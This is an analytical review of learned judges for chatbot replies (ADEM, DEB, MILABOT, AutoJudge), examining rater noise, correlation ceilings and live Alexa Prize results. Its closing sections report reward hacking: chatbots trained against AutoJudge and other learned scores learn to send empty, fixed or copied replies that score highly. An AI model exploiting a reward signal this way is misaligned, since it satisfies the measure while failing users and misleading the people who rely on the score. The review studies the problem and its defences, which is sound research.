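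Lowe traces ADEM's preference for short replies to the people who wrote the human replies. The instructions had asked for longer replies, but the pay was poor and there was no bonus for length. Judging by the worker IDs, Lowe believes a small group wrote most of the replies as fast as they could. The human replies also got the highest ratings, so shorter replies tended to be rated higher, and ADEM could use shortness as a sign that a human had written the reply.

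The original paper had offered a different explanation, that raters prefer short replies because these fit more contexts. If so, short replies should get higher ratings even among replies from the same source, whereas most of that advantage should disappear within each source if short replies scored well only because humans wrote more of them. This would be quick to check with the ratings, but they remain private.

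In the retrospective, Lowe also describes cherry-picking the conversations that illustrate ADEM's scores in the paper's main text, two where it did well and one where it did badly. Lowe remembers looking for scores outside the range of 2 to 3, because most fell within it. The clustering that Sai and colleagues measured was therefore visible to the ADEM team before they published their paper.

### No correlation with the students' ratings

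The most damaging item in the retrospective is an experiment that the paper left out. The team had run ADEM on the ratings from their 2016 study, which came from computer science volunteers, not crowdworkers. ADEM's scores did not correlate with those ratings at all. The team had expected this for the technical Ubuntu conversations, but not for the Twitter ones. At the time, they attributed it to the different raters and data collection method. Lowe now thinks it should have been a red flag and that the paper should have mentioned it.

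This is the closest anyone came to testing ADEM on new raters. The volunteers came from a different population, whereas all of ADEM's other test ratings came from the crowd that had supplied its training data. Most of the chatbots were not new, however, since both datasets used TF-IDF, the Dual Encoder and HRED.

Noisy ratings can't explain the failure. Liu and colleagues had volunteers rate the same 100 Twitter replies and kept 23 of the 25 raters, so each reply's average was much more reliable than the single ratings in ADEM's data. If ADEM had worked as well here as on its own data, it should have reached a correlation of about 0.55, based on the rough noise ceiling of 0.79 estimated earlier for single ratings. Lowe doesn't report the correlation it reached. With 100 replies, a weak true correlation of 0.1 or 0.2 could still be indistinguishable from zero, but one of 0.4 or 0.5 would almost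 certainly have been detected.

It would be too quick to conclude that students and crowdworkers want different things from a reply, because several other things changed as well:

- There were only 20 Twitter contexts, all from a different sample.
- One reply to each context was a random utterance, a source that ADEM had never met.
- Different people wrote the human replies. If ADEM had learned to recognize replies dashed off by hurried workers, it would have lost that cue here, even if the students had exactly the same tastes as the crowd.
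- The 2016 data had markers for the speakers in the text, and the retrospective doesn't say whether the team removed them before running ADEM.

The result shows that ADEM's agreement with people did not carry over to a very similar dataset, but not which of the changes was responsible. Two inexpensive experiments could have helped to find out. Students could have rated ADEM's own test replies, changing only the raters, or crowdworkers could have rated the 2016 replies, changing the replies but keeping the same kind of rater.

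### Training on misleading replies

Lowe's main recommendation was to collect better data. Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining*, did so with DailyDialog++. Annotators wrote five relevant replies for each of 19,071 contexts from DailyDialog, and five misleading replies for 11,429 of them. The misleading replies borrow words or themes from the context but don't answer it. When someone boasts about doing 30 push-ups a minute, one misleading reply says to push up the window and look out for a minute.

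The annotators had to avoid short generic replies and write at least eight to ten words. This addresses the problem of hurried writers, but it also means the data can't be used to test whether a judge overrates generic replies. Each reply has a label, relevant or irrelevant, instead of a rating from 1 to 5.

Sai and colleagues trained ADEM further on the relevant replies, with a target score of 5, and on irrelevant replies drawn at random from other conversations, with a target of 1. It then classified 64.74% of test replies correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and its scores still clustered around the middle of the scale. So its main problem had not been a shortage of examples or of extreme ratings. The remaining possible causes are the encoder and the linear formula, and this experiment can't separate their effects.

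Their own judge, DEB, gives a better idea of which matters more. It is based on BERT, a language model that Google had trained on books and Wikipedia, and was trained further on 727 million pairs of contexts and replies from Reddit. It reads the context and the reply together and turns them into a single vector. Its last step is also linear, apart from a function that converts the result into a probability. Yet DEB classified 88.27% of the relevant and random replies correctly. A linear last step evidently doesn't limit a judge much if training can change its input vectors.

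DEB did much worse on the misleading replies than on the random ones, accepting 54% of them as relevant compared with 11%. It seems to have relied heavily on whether a reply was about the same subject as the context. It also accepted 60% of relevant replies after the researchers had reversed their words, down from 88% when the replies were intact. This was still better than ADEM, whose scores did not fall on average when the words were reversed.

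Training DEB on misleading replies as well raised its accuracy on the test with misleading replies from 66.75% to 92.65%, without lowering its accuracy on random ones. Training on only 500 misleading replies raised the share it correctly rejected from 45.6% to 70.85%. After training, the conicity of the vectors for relevant and misleading replies taken together fell from 0.74 to 0.35, while the relevant replies stayed close to each other. This supports the view that conicity depends on how an encoder is trained and is not fixed by the formula.

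Some of the improvement may come from new surface features. The misleading replies average 13.8 words and the relevant ones 10.1, so length again helps to predict the label, with shorter replies again more likely to be relevant. RUBER-Large, an older type of judge built on recurrent networks, was trained with only misleading replies as its bad examples. It then scored 90.49% on the test with misleading replies but 63.99% on the one with random replies, which ought to be easier. A judge that had learned relevance would not do worse on the easier test, so RUBER-Large had probably learned what the annotators' misleading replies look like, whether from their length, their borrowed words or something else in the style. DEB showed much less of this problem, scoring 86.24% on random replies after the same training.

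Classifying these replies is also a different task from rating a chatbot. Sai and colleagues collected human ratings of replies from five chatbots and compared them with each judge's scores. DEB, trained without the misleading replies, had a Pearson correlation of 0.440 with the ratings and a Spearman correlation of 0.523. Its Pearson correlation was about the same as ADEM's original 0.436, but the data were different, and averages of five raters are easier to predict than the single ratings used to test ADEM. Another BERT-based judge had classified 74.67% of the relevant and random replies correctly, but its correlation with the ratings was 0.016. The reason for wanting a better judge was to agree more closely with people about real chatbots, but the researchers don't report whether training on misleading replies improved that agreement.

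General-purpose language models have since made the misleading replies much less of a problem. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DRE*, found that GPT-4, OpenAI's model from 2023, rejected 97.40% of them without any training on the dataset. It accepted only 80.43% of the relevant replies, so its more common error was rejecting a good reply. Scrambled or mismatched text still fooled some small models. Šindelář and Bojar (2025), in *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab*, tested models that scored answers to questions about a text on a scale from 0 to 100. When they shuffled the words of an answer or swapped the text for an unrelated one, the average score from GPT-4.1-nano fell from 66 to 13, while the average from Mistral-7b fell only from 62 to 55. These averages combine the two kinds of change.

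## MILABOT: a judge trained on 200,000 crowd labels and tested with real users

All of these tests compared judges' scores with ratings from people who had only read the conversations. In 2017, a team at the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms (MILA), including three of ADEM's developers, built a learned judge into a working chatbot called MILABOT. The people who talked to it scored their own conversations.

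MILABOT competed in the Alexa Prize, Amazon's $2.5 million contest for university teams. *Conversational AI* (Ram, Prasad and colleagues, 2018) describes how the contest worked. A user told an Alexa device "let's chat", and Amazon connected them to one of 15 chatbots without telling them which. After the conversation, Alexa asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how they felt about speaking with that chatbot again.

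### Choosing one reply from many

*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2017) describes MILABOT, which had 22 response models that could each propose a reply. Some filled in templates, some retrieved comments from Reddit or the Washington Post, and others searched the web or recited facts. When a user mentioned having two rabbits, one model proposed a fact about what male and female rabbits are called, and another proposed "bye doggie". A few replies, such as the chatbot's answer to a question about its name, took priority over all others. Otherwise MILABOT needed a method for choosing among the candidates, called a policy. One policy was to score them all with a judge and use the one with the highest score.

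This judge had no reference reply, because nobody has written one in a live conversation. Its input was 1,458 features computed from the context and the candidate reply, including averaged word vectors, words shared with the context, and whether the reply contained a negation or a question word. One feature marked replies containing only very short words or stop-words (common words such as "the" and "what"). Another identified the response model that had produced the reply, so this judge received as an input the source information that ADEM may have learned to recognize.

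A neural network turned the features into five probabilities, one for each label from "very poor" to "excellent". The score was the expected label:

score = 1p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + 4p₄ + 5p₅.

Take two invented candidates, one safe and one risky:

| | Very poor | Poor | Acceptable | Good | Excellent | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe reply | 0 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0 | 3.00 |
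| Risky reply | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 3.10 |

For the risky reply, the sum is 0.40 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20 + 2.25 = 3.10, so MILABOT would choose it despite a 40% chance that it is very poor. If very poor replies had a weight of 0 instead of 1, the risky reply would score 2.70 and lose. The researchers fixed the weights at 1 to 5 because they had no data to fit them, and they acknowledged that the score might not match what users wanted.

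### What the crowd labels showed

Crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk read the last few utterances of a real conversation with an early MILABOT and rated how appropriate each of four candidate replies was. The team collected 199,678 labels and used 137,549 to train the judge, 23,298 to choose its settings and 38,831 to test it.

The judge's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.40 and a Spearman correlation of 0.38 with the test labels. Their mean squared error was 1.10, 15% lower than the 1.30 from always predicting the average. A correlation of 0.40 should give about that reduction (0.40² = 0.16), so the scores were probably well calibrated, but they explained little of the variation. ADEM had reached a correlation of 0.436 with about a fiftieth as many training labels, or 0.363 without the reference reply. The datasets differ too much for an exact comparison, but the extra labels did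 not produce a much better judge.

Serban and colleagues also tested the judge as a policy. For each test conversation, it picked one of the replies that crowdworkers had already rated. Its picks averaged 2.63, although about 46% were poor or very poor. A simple rule averaged 2.25. It used an answer from Evi, Amazon's question-answering service, when there was one, and otherwise a reply from Alicebot, a collection of conversational templates. Serban, Sankar and colleagues (2018), in *The Bottleneck Simulator*, call the rule a strong baseline, since Evi had taken a decade to build and Alicebot had thousands of templates.

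### Correcting the ratings by hand

The researchers read through the labels and found that crowdworkers often overrated generic replies. Such a reply may be acceptable once but becomes tiresome when a chatbot keeps using it. The crowdworkers saw at most four utterances of context, so they could hardly have noticed repetition over a long conversation.

The team changed the labels by hand before training:

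- For four response models that produced mostly generic replies, including Alicebot, they lowered every 5 to a 4.
- For replies made up only of stop-words, they lowered the label by one level.

They also capped the labels of a fifth model at 2, but only because it had a bug while they were collecting ratings.

These corrections are crude. Even a specific question, such as the one Alicebot asked a Star Wars fan about what they had liked about the film's robots, could no longer receive a 5. A generic reply that crowdworkers had rated 4 kept that rating unless it consisted only of stop-words. The team did not report training a judge on the original labels, so it is unknown how much the corrections helped. Google's later chatbots Meena and LaMDA used separate ratings of specificity instead.

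The corrections also make the test results harder to interpret. Serban and colleagues describe making them before they split the data, so the test labels presumably contain them too. The judge could easily learn to predict the corrections, because its input included which model produced a reply and whether the reply consisted of stop-words. Part of the 0.40 correlation may therefore be agreement with the researchers' rules.

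They also put the simple rule at a disadvantage because it relied on Alicebot, whose replies could no longer be labelled "excellent". This may partly explain why the judge's picks got that label about 8% of the time, more than twice as often as the rule's. The cap probably doesn't account for all of the 0.38-point difference in average score. For that, more than a third of the rule's replies would have needed an original score of 5, which is unlikely given a corrected average of only 2.25.

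The team had less success with a separate judge that chose among 35 stock replies, such as "I don't know" and "Was that a question?". They trained it on part of a set of 12,000 rated pairs of user remarks and stock replies, but its correlation with the test ratings was only 0.05 by Pearson and 0.07 by Spearman. The researchers suggest collecting more data, but the problem may also be that stock replies suit almost any remark about equally well, which leaves little for a judge to learn. Unlike the reply judge, this one couldn't gain anything by recognizing which response model produced a reply, because all its candidates came from the same model. The researchers don't report the reply judge's correlation within each response model.

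### The same judge with real users

In the first live experiment, from July 29 to August 6, 2017, MILABOT assigned users at random to one of six policies, and about 200 people rated each. The team counted only each person's first rating. The policy that chose replies using the judge averaged 2.80 ± 0.21, which was 0.06 below the simple rule's 2.86 ± 0.22 (95% confidence intervals). With crowdworkers, the judge had scored 0.38 higher than the rule.

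With groups this small, the difference has a margin of error of about 0.30. The judge could have been anywhere from 0.36 worse than the rule to 0.24 better, so the experiment doesn't show that it was worse. It does suggest that the judge's large advantage on crowd labels did not carry over to users. The two sets of scores have different spreads, so they are better compared in standard deviations. The standard deviation was about 1.3 for crowd labels of the chosen replies, and Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems*, report 1.5 for users' scores across the competition. The judge led by 0.30 standard deviations with the crowd, whereas the most favourable end of the interval for users is a lead of only 0.16.

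A sentiment classifier marked 8.1% of users' remarks to the judge's version as negative, compared with 5.6% for the rule, a larger difference than chance would usually produce. It also marked more remarks as positive (4.0% against 2.8%), though that difference could be due to chance. A policy that takes risks would be expected to draw more of both, and the crowd labels did vary more for the judge's picks than for the rule's.

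Speech recognition errors complicate the comparison. The team found several in most of the conversations they inspected. Amazon gave teams the recognized text but not the audio, so the judge and presumably the crowdworkers assessed replies to that text. A reply could suit the text and still make no sense to the user, who had said something else. Random assignment makes users' voices and rooms similar across policies, but a policy that invites longer, freer answers may cause more errors.

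Many users also left without giving a score. Shalyminov, Dušek and Lemon (2018), who describe a rival chatbot, Alana, in *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation*, note that users rated fewer than half of the conversations in the competition. Serban and colleagues suspect that users who left without giving a score were more often dissatisfied. If a policy drove away more unhappy users before they gave a score, its average would be too high.

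I think the gap for MILABOT came more from rating isolated replies than from differences between crowdworkers and users. More than a thousand Amazon employees also talked to the 15 chatbots and scored them. Ram and colleagues report that the employees scored the chatbots 20% lower on average than ordinary users did, but the two groups' rankings correlated at 0.93. So two groups could agree closely when both had held the conversations themselves, although ranking 15 chatbots of very different quality is fairly easy.

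### Fitting a judge to whole conversations

Serban and colleagues describe the choice of training data as a trade-off between bias and variance. The crowd labels were plentiful and gave a fairly precise estimate, but they didn't measure what the team wanted. Users' final scores did, but there were far fewer of them, and each covered a whole conversation.

The team therefore also built a conversation judge using users' scores from 4,340 conversations, 1,085 of which they kept for testing. The judge used linear regression on 23 features, including the reply judge's five probabilities, the sentiment of the user's last remark, the number of words in the reply and the number of turns so far. The researchers don't report how much weight reply length received.

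During training, the target for every reply was the final score of its conversation. The judge's predictions had a Spearman correlation of 0.19 with users' scores in the test conversations. Its squared error was 0.96, compared with 0.99 for predicting the average score.

Even a perfect judge of single replies would do poorly on this test. Suppose a user's score is simply the average quality of *n* replies, and that their qualities are independent with variance σ². The average then has variance σ²/n, and its covariance with the quality of any one reply is also σ²/n. The correlation between one reply's quality and the final score is

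(σ²/n) / (σ × σ/√n) = 1/√n.

With 15 replies, the limit is 0.26. Replies in the same conversation tend to be of similar quality, which would raise the limit, while users' moods and expectations would lower it. *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* (2020) also notes that an Alexa Prize conversation can have good and bad parts, and that its rating doesn't apply equally to both.

More data seems to help. Ram and colleagues trained a judge on 60,000 rated conversations and reached a Spearman correlation of 0.352. Shalyminov and colleagues drew 500,000 examples from over 100,000 rated conversations, again giving each reply the rating of its conversation. In a test, their judge correctly distinguished replies that users had praised from random ones 84.7% of the time.

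But a version trained to predict the length of the conversation instead of its rating did almost as well, at 82.4%, and reached 87% with more data. Length and rating had a correlation of only 0.11 in these conversations. *Offline and Online Satisfaction Prediction in Open-Domain Conversational Systems* (2020) found a similarly low 0.095 in data from the following year's competition. Both judges may have learned which of Alana's components users tend to praise, since the component's name was among their inputs. That could explain why they did similarly well despite having almost unrelated targets. Users often praised jokes and interesting facts, so a judge could pass this test partly by recognizing the components that supplied them.

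MILA's team used the conversation judge to adjust the reply judge, then used the adjusted version to choose replies in the first live experiment. Its average score was 2.74 ± 0.21, the lowest of the six policies, and its conversations were the shortest. The difference from the unadjusted judge could easily be due to chance, but there was no sign of an improvement.

### Training in simulation with the same judge

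The best result came from a policy that used the original reply judge as its reward. The team built a simulator that classified the user's latest remark by type, sentiment and whether it was generic, which gave 60 possible states. Each step of a simulated conversation worked as follows:

1. The simulator drew a recorded conversation whose last remark matched the current state.
2. The policy chose a reply to it.
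3. The reply judge supplied the reward, the expected label on a scale from −2 for very poor to 2 for excellent.
4. Small neural networks, fitted to about 500,000 recorded exchanges, predicted what sort of remark the user would make next, which set the new state.

The policy started as a copy of the reply judge, and training changed only its final layer. It learned to maximize the sum of present and future rewards, with each further turn counting at most half as much as the one before. A policy trained this way can choose a lower-scoring reply if that reply is likely to lead to a better conversation.

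In the first live experiment, the simulation-trained policy scored 3.15 ± 0.20, compared with 2.80 for choosing by the judge directly. On crowd labels the two were nearly equal, at 2.64 and 2.63. The policy's replies were also less generic, averaging 1.98 noun phrases, compared with 1.75 for the judge's picks and 1.05 for the simple rule's. It often chose a fact or a newspaper comment where the judge would have chosen a template. So the reply judge may have been a useful reward even though always choosing its top-scoring reply did no better than the rule.

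This gain may be smaller than it looks. In the simulator, the policy and the reply judge both earned an average reward of −0.15 per turn, so it isn't clear that users liked the policy because it planned ahead. The highest of six noisy averages also tends to be partly due to luck. Serban and colleagues report that the policy beat every other policy significantly, but they used a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the expected direction. Based on the published margins, a two-tailed test against the simple rule would give a p-value of about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

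The team then ran two more experiments, comparing this policy only with one they had trained directly on users' final scores. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot (Short Version)* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2018) reports about 600 scores per policy for the second experiment. The margins of error in the third suggest about 300 per policy.

| Policy | July 29 – August 6 | August 6 – 15 | August 15 – 21 |
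| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple rule | 2.86 ± 0.22 | – | – |
| Highest score from the reply judge | 2.80 ± 0.21 | – | – |
| Trained in simulation | 3.15 ± 0.20 | 2.92 ± 0.12 | 3.06 ± 0.17 |
| Trained on users' scores | 2.86 ± 0.21 | 3.06 ± 0.12 | 3.03 ± 0.18 |

The simulation-trained policy lost its lead in the second experiment, where the policy trained on users' scores did better. The two were almost level in the third, and neither of these differences was statistically significant. On average across the three experiments, with more weight on the more precise differences, the simulation-trained policy was behind by 0.01, with a margin of error of 0.13.

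The researchers suggest that the users had changed. Many early users seemed to be children on summer holiday, who may have tolerated risky replies more readily. Later users had had time to try rival chatbots and come to expect more. This explanation is plausible, but nobody recorded users' ages, and chance could explain much of the swing.

Serban and colleagues point out that the policy trained on users' scores did much better in the later experiments than the other policies did in the first. But it scored only 2.86 in the first experiment, the same as the simple rule, so the later users may just have rated it more generously. The team never tested the reply judge or the simple rule again, so the only evidence that training in simulation improved on either of them comes from the first experiment.

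## AutoJudge: rater disagreement, unseen chatbots and use as a training reward

MILABOT could only choose among replies that its response models had already proposed. In *Towards a Metric for Automated Conversational Dialogue System Evaluation and Improvement*, Deriu and Cieliebak (2019) trained a chatbot to write its own replies, using scores from a learned judge called AutoJudge as the reward. AutoJudge agreed fairly well with people, even about chatbots that were missing from its training data, but the chatbot trained on its scores learned to send empty replies.

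### Chatbots talking to themselves

ADEM scored replies to conversations between people, and it needed a reference reply. A chatbot's conversation with a user is not between people and has no reference reply, so Deriu and Cieliebak had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other and collected ratings of the dialogues. They trained five chatbots on Twitter conversations. Four of them (Seq2Seq, HRED, VHRED and MrRNN) write replies word by word, and the fifth, the Dual Encoder, selects existing messages. Each chatbot produced ten turns from each of the same 100 contexts, which gave 500 dialogues and 5,000 turns.

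Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated the quality of every turn from 1 to 5. The researchers accepted only workers from four English-speaking countries because the messages were full of slang. They paid 15 cents for a task they expected to take 60 to 90 seconds, or six to nine dollars an hour.

AutoJudge's formula is ADEM's without the reference reply:

score = (**c**ᵀM**r̂** − α) / β.

As in ADEM, the encoder comes from VHRED and stays fixed, so training adjusts only the matrix M. Deriu and Cieliebak also tried nonlinear transformations of the vectors, but these brought no improvement. This is another reason to doubt that ADEM's linear formula was its main problem.

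### How MACE combines three ratings

The researchers combined each turn's three ratings into a single label using MACE rather than the mean. *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) introduced the method to deal with crowdworkers who click through tasks without reading them.

MACE assumes that every item has one correct label, and that each rater either copies that label or ignores the item and answers from personal habit, such as always choosing the first option. A rater's trust value is the probability that they copy the correct label. Nobody knows the correct labels or the trust values in advance, so MACE estimates them together. It works out how probable each label is given the current trust values, uses those probabilities to update the trust values, and repeats.

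If a rater with trust θ spreads their guesses evenly over five labels, their vote multiplies the odds of the label they chose, against any other, by

1 + 5θ / (1 − θ).

Suppose a rater with a trust of 0.8 gives a turn a 2, while two raters with a trust of 0.15 each give it a 4. The mean rating is 3.3 and the majority rating is 4. MACE weights the 2 by a factor of 21 and each 4 by a factor of 1.9, which gives the 2 a probability of 76%, the 4 a probability of 13%, and the 1, 3 and 5 about 4% each.

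A 3 would be a natural compromise here, but under MACE it is no more likely than a 1 or a 5, because the model treats the five ratings as unrelated categories. That makes sense for the tasks on which Hovy and colleagues tested it, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. On that task, MACE recovered 93% of the correct labels, compared with 90% for a majority vote. But quality ratings have an order, and it isn't clear that they have a correct answer.

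The average trust value in the AutoJudge data was only 0.15. Deriu and Cieliebak attribute this to how subjective the task is, but some of it must come from using MACE on an ordered scale. Raters who give a 4 and a 5 have mostly agreed, but MACE counts this as a disagreement. In MACE's model, if guesses are evenly spread, the correlation between two raters is the product of their trust values, which would be about 0.02 for two average raters. The actual median correlation was 0.403.

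### The highest correlation a judge could reach

Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, sets out the standard way to calculate a noise ceiling. Every turn has a true score T, which is the average rating that the whole crowd would give it, and each actual rating is T plus an error e. The errors average zero and are unrelated to T and to each other. The reliability of a single rating is the share of its variance that comes from T:

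ρ₁ = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(e)).

This is also the correlation between two raters, because T is all that their ratings have in common. Averaging *n* raters divides the error variance by *n*, so the reliability of their mean is

ρₙ = nρ₁ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ₁).

A perfect judge gives each turn its true score. Its covariance with the mean rating is Var(T), so its correlation with the mean rating is the standard deviation of T divided by that of the mean, which equals √ρₙ. With 0.403 as the reliability of one rater, the reliability of a mean of three is

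3 × 0.403 / (1 + 2 × 0.403) ≈ 0.67,

and the noise ceiling is √0.67, or about 0.82.

Uto also derives a lower benchmark, for a judge whose errors are as large as one human rater's. Such a judge's correlation with the mean rating would be √(ρ₁ρₙ), or 0.52 here.

| Compared with | Perfect judge | One more human rater |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A single rater | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| The mean of three raters | 0.82 | 0.52 |

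The benchmark for a perfect judge is easy to confuse with the benchmark for a single human, but the two can differ widely. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), raters of spoken English agreed about as well as the AutoJudge raters, with an average correlation of 0.393. With 80 raters, a perfect judge could reach a correlation of 0.99 with their mean rating, but the benchmark for a single human was only about 0.60.

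The assumptions behind the 0.82 are only roughly true:

- The calculation calls for an average Pearson correlation, whereas 0.403 is a median Spearman correlation.
- It treats all raters as equally reliable.
- Correlation ignores how harsh each rater is, but if different people rate different dialogues, differences in harshness add noise to the means. The true ceiling would then be lower.
- Errors that raters share count as part of T. If the whole crowd overrates some surface feature, a "perfect" judge overrates it too.

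The formulas are accurate when there are enough ratings to check them. *SCRIBE* (2026), which had at least eight ratings per item, also estimated its ceilings by correlating two halves of the raters, and the results matched the formulas' values to within 0.005. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) estimates the ceiling from the spread of each item's ratings, which allows raters to disagree more on some items than on others. It needs at least three ratings per item, so the AutoJudge data would just qualify.

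MACE makes the figure more uncertain. When three raters choose three different numbers, which would happen 48% of the time by chance, MACE's label is roughly the rating from the rater it weights most heavily, so it may be little more reliable than a single rating. The ceiling against MACE's labels is therefore probably between 0.63 and 0.82, though it could be higher if MACE identifies careful raters very well.

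### New contexts and unseen chatbots

Deriu and Cieliebak tested AutoJudge on unseen contexts and on unseen chatbots. In the first test, they repeatedly held out ten of the 100 contexts, with all the dialogues that began from them, and AutoJudge's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.577 with the labels. In the second, they held out one chatbot at a time, and the average Spearman correlation was 0.53. The corresponding Pearson correlations were 0.573 and 0.544.

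Both results are slightly above the 0.52 expected of one more human rater. A correlation of 0.577 implies that AutoJudge correlates with the crowd's true opinion at about 0.71 if the ceiling is 0.82, or 0.91 if the ceiling is 0.63. Its scores were still off by an average of 0.93 points on new contexts and 0.98 on unseen chatbots. Always answering 3 would be off by 1.2 points, because the five labels were about equally common.

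The result for unseen chatbots is more surprising, since ADEM's correlation had averaged only 0.13 on replies from a source missing from its training data. Both that figure and AutoJudge's 0.53 measure agreement within one chatbot at a time, so AutoJudge can't have reached 0.53 by recognizing which chatbot wrote a reply. But the unseen chatbots had much in common with those in the training data. All five learned from the same Twitter data, four of them generate text in similar ways, and they started from the same 100 contexts. AutoJudge's encoder also came from VHRED, so VHRED was never entirely unseen.

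AutoJudge may also have learned that dialogues get worse as they go on, which is true of every chatbot in the study. The paper's appendix gives the scores for three randomly chosen dialogues, which have 29 turns in total. Across these turns, position in the dialogue has a Pearson correlation of −0.66 with the human ratings and −0.75 with AutoJudge's scores. The human ratings and AutoJudge's scores correlate at 0.77, which drops to about 0.55 after adjusting for position. The sample is far too small to show how much position matters in the full data, but it suggests that AutoJudge used both position and something else.

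The formula allows this because AutoJudge's score has a part, **c**ᵀM**r̄**, that depends only on the context, where **r̄** is the average reply vector. ADEM's score similarly had a part that depended only on the reply. Position is a surface feature in this data, since coming late doesn't in itself make a reply bad. Correlations computed separately for each position would remove its effect, but Deriu and Cieliebak don't report them.

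They did not hold out raters either. The same workers could label both the training and test data, and the researchers don't describe fitting MACE separately to each set. The tests therefore show that AutoJudge carried over to similar chatbots rated by the same crowd, but they don't show whether a different crowd would agree with it.

### Choosing the best of five replies

In the first practical use, all five chatbots proposed a reply to each context and AutoJudge picked the one it scored highest. The researchers generated dialogues this way from 100 new contexts, and also with each chatbot on its own. Crowdworkers then rated whole dialogues.

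| System | Average rating of dialogues |
| --- | --- |
| AutoJudge choosing among all five | 3.47 |
| Seq2Seq | 3.31 |
| VHRED | 3.20 |
| HRED | 2.78 |
| MrRNN | 2.37 |
| Dual Encoder | 2.02 |

The five chatbots average 2.74, so AutoJudge's choices were probably much better than random ones. But a judge that had learned only to recognize Seq2Seq's replies would always choose them and score 3.31. AutoJudge scored 0.16 points higher than that, which is the only sign here that it could identify when another chatbot had done better.

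Deriu and Cieliebak give no margin of error for the 0.16 gain. With 100 independent dialogues per system, it would be statistically significant only if the ratings had a standard deviation below about 0.58, which is narrow for a five-point scale. Using the same contexts for every system may have reduced the noise somewhat. The gain is encouraging, but I wouldn't put much weight on its exact size.

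### Training a chatbot against AutoJudge

In the second use, the researchers trained HRED by reinforcement learning with AutoJudge's score as the reward. The chatbot produced dialogues, AutoJudge scored every reply, and the researchers summed the scores in each dialogue. Training then made replies from high-scoring dialogues more probable. The published objective has no penalty for moving away from the original chatbot.

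Over 80 rounds, the total score rose from 21.74 to 37.41, but the dialogues became incoherent or useless. If these dialogues had ten turns, like the rated ones, the score per turn rose from about 2.2 to 3.7. Chatbots tended to score highly when their replies were empty or repetitive, or when they gave the same reply to everything. In the run described in the appendix, where the total peaked at 37, every reply was empty.

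AutoJudge had picked good replies from a list of five, but when used as a training reward, it rewarded empty replies. During selection, it could choose a reply only if one of the chatbots had proposed it, so the chance of choosing that reply was at most the sum of the chatbots' chances of proposing it. If each chatbot sent an empty reply once in 10,000 times, AutoJudge could choose one at most five times in 10,000, however highly it scored them. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because it can make a reply a little more probable in every round until the chatbot writes nothing else. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) also reports that selection returns only what the original model produced, whereas training can make extremely rare behaviour common.

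MILABOT supports this explanation. Its simulation-trained policy also learned from a judge's scores, but it only chose among candidate replies, and it did not collapse. The risk therefore seems to come from letting the chatbot write freely rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

Selection also becomes risky with enough candidates. Wahi gives an invented example with five possible outputs, one of which is rare and poor but gets the highest score. The average true quality is 0.31 without selection, peaks at 0.68 when the judge picks from eight candidates, and falls towards 0.10 with thousands, because the overrated output is then almost always among them. If the judge instead overrates a common bad output, picking from only five candidates lowers the true quality to about 0.03. AutoJudge's training data came from the same chatbots whose replies it later chose among, so it had a chance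 to learn their common mistakes.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect with language models, using a large reward model in place of human raters. True quality first rose and then fell, both when they selected among more and more candidates and when they trained by reinforcement learning. The peak was higher with reinforcement learning. AutoJudge's result was worse, since Deriu and Cieliebak report no stage at which the training improved the dialogues.

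### Why the negative examples did not help

Deriu and Cieliebak think AutoJudge failed because its training data did not cover such replies. All 5,000 rated turns came from fully trained chatbots, which seldom send empty replies or repeat themselves endlessly. AutoJudge had learned to tell these chatbots' better replies from their worse ones, but its training did not determine how it would score an empty reply. They also suspect the dataset was too small.

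More data of the same kind would probably help only slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studies how far a chatbot can safely be optimized against a reward model fitted to M comparisons between replies. It measures distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the optimized chatbot's replies, of the natural logarithm of how many times likelier each reply has become. The useful distance grows only with log M, so ten times as much data adds 2.3. For comparison, choosing the best of five replies from one chatbot covers a distance of at most 0.81, and always sending a reply that used to appear once in 10,000 times covers 9.2. The result is about comparisons rather than ratings, so it applies to AutoJudge only loosely.

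To show AutoJudge some bad replies, Deriu and Cieliebak added artificial negative examples to its training data. This did not improve the reinforcement learning, and AutoJudge's Pearson correlation with the ratings fell to 0.50. They don't say what the examples were or why they didn't help, but there are at least two plausible reasons.

One possible explanation is that AutoJudge could adjust only a single matrix. Lowering the score of an empty reply also lowers the scores of other replies with similar vectors, which may include good short ones. That would explain why the correlation fell. Another is that the examples may have missed the bad replies that training would find. Training can then shift the chatbot to another kind of bad reply that still scores well.

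The second reason is more convincing in light of a later study, which produced the fixed question about a car that fooled MAUDE. Deriu and colleagues trained Blenderbot, a much more capable chatbot, using each of six scores as the reward on three datasets. In 13 of the 18 combinations, Blenderbot learned to give a fixed reply. In three it copied the context, and in two it filled in a template. One of the exploited scores had a Spearman correlation of between 0.52 and 0.61 with human ratings, about the same as AutoJudge's, so good agreement on ordinary replies did not prevent exploitation. Deriu and colleagues wrote that they knew of no remedy.

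Negative examples have since worked better when researchers took them from the judge's own mistakes. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot to find replies that one reward model scored highly and a second scored poorly. They added about 1,000 of these replies to the training data as bad examples, retrained the reward model from scratch and searched again. After two rounds, they found no new ones. Chatbots could then train against the improved reward model for three times as many steps before their replies got worse.

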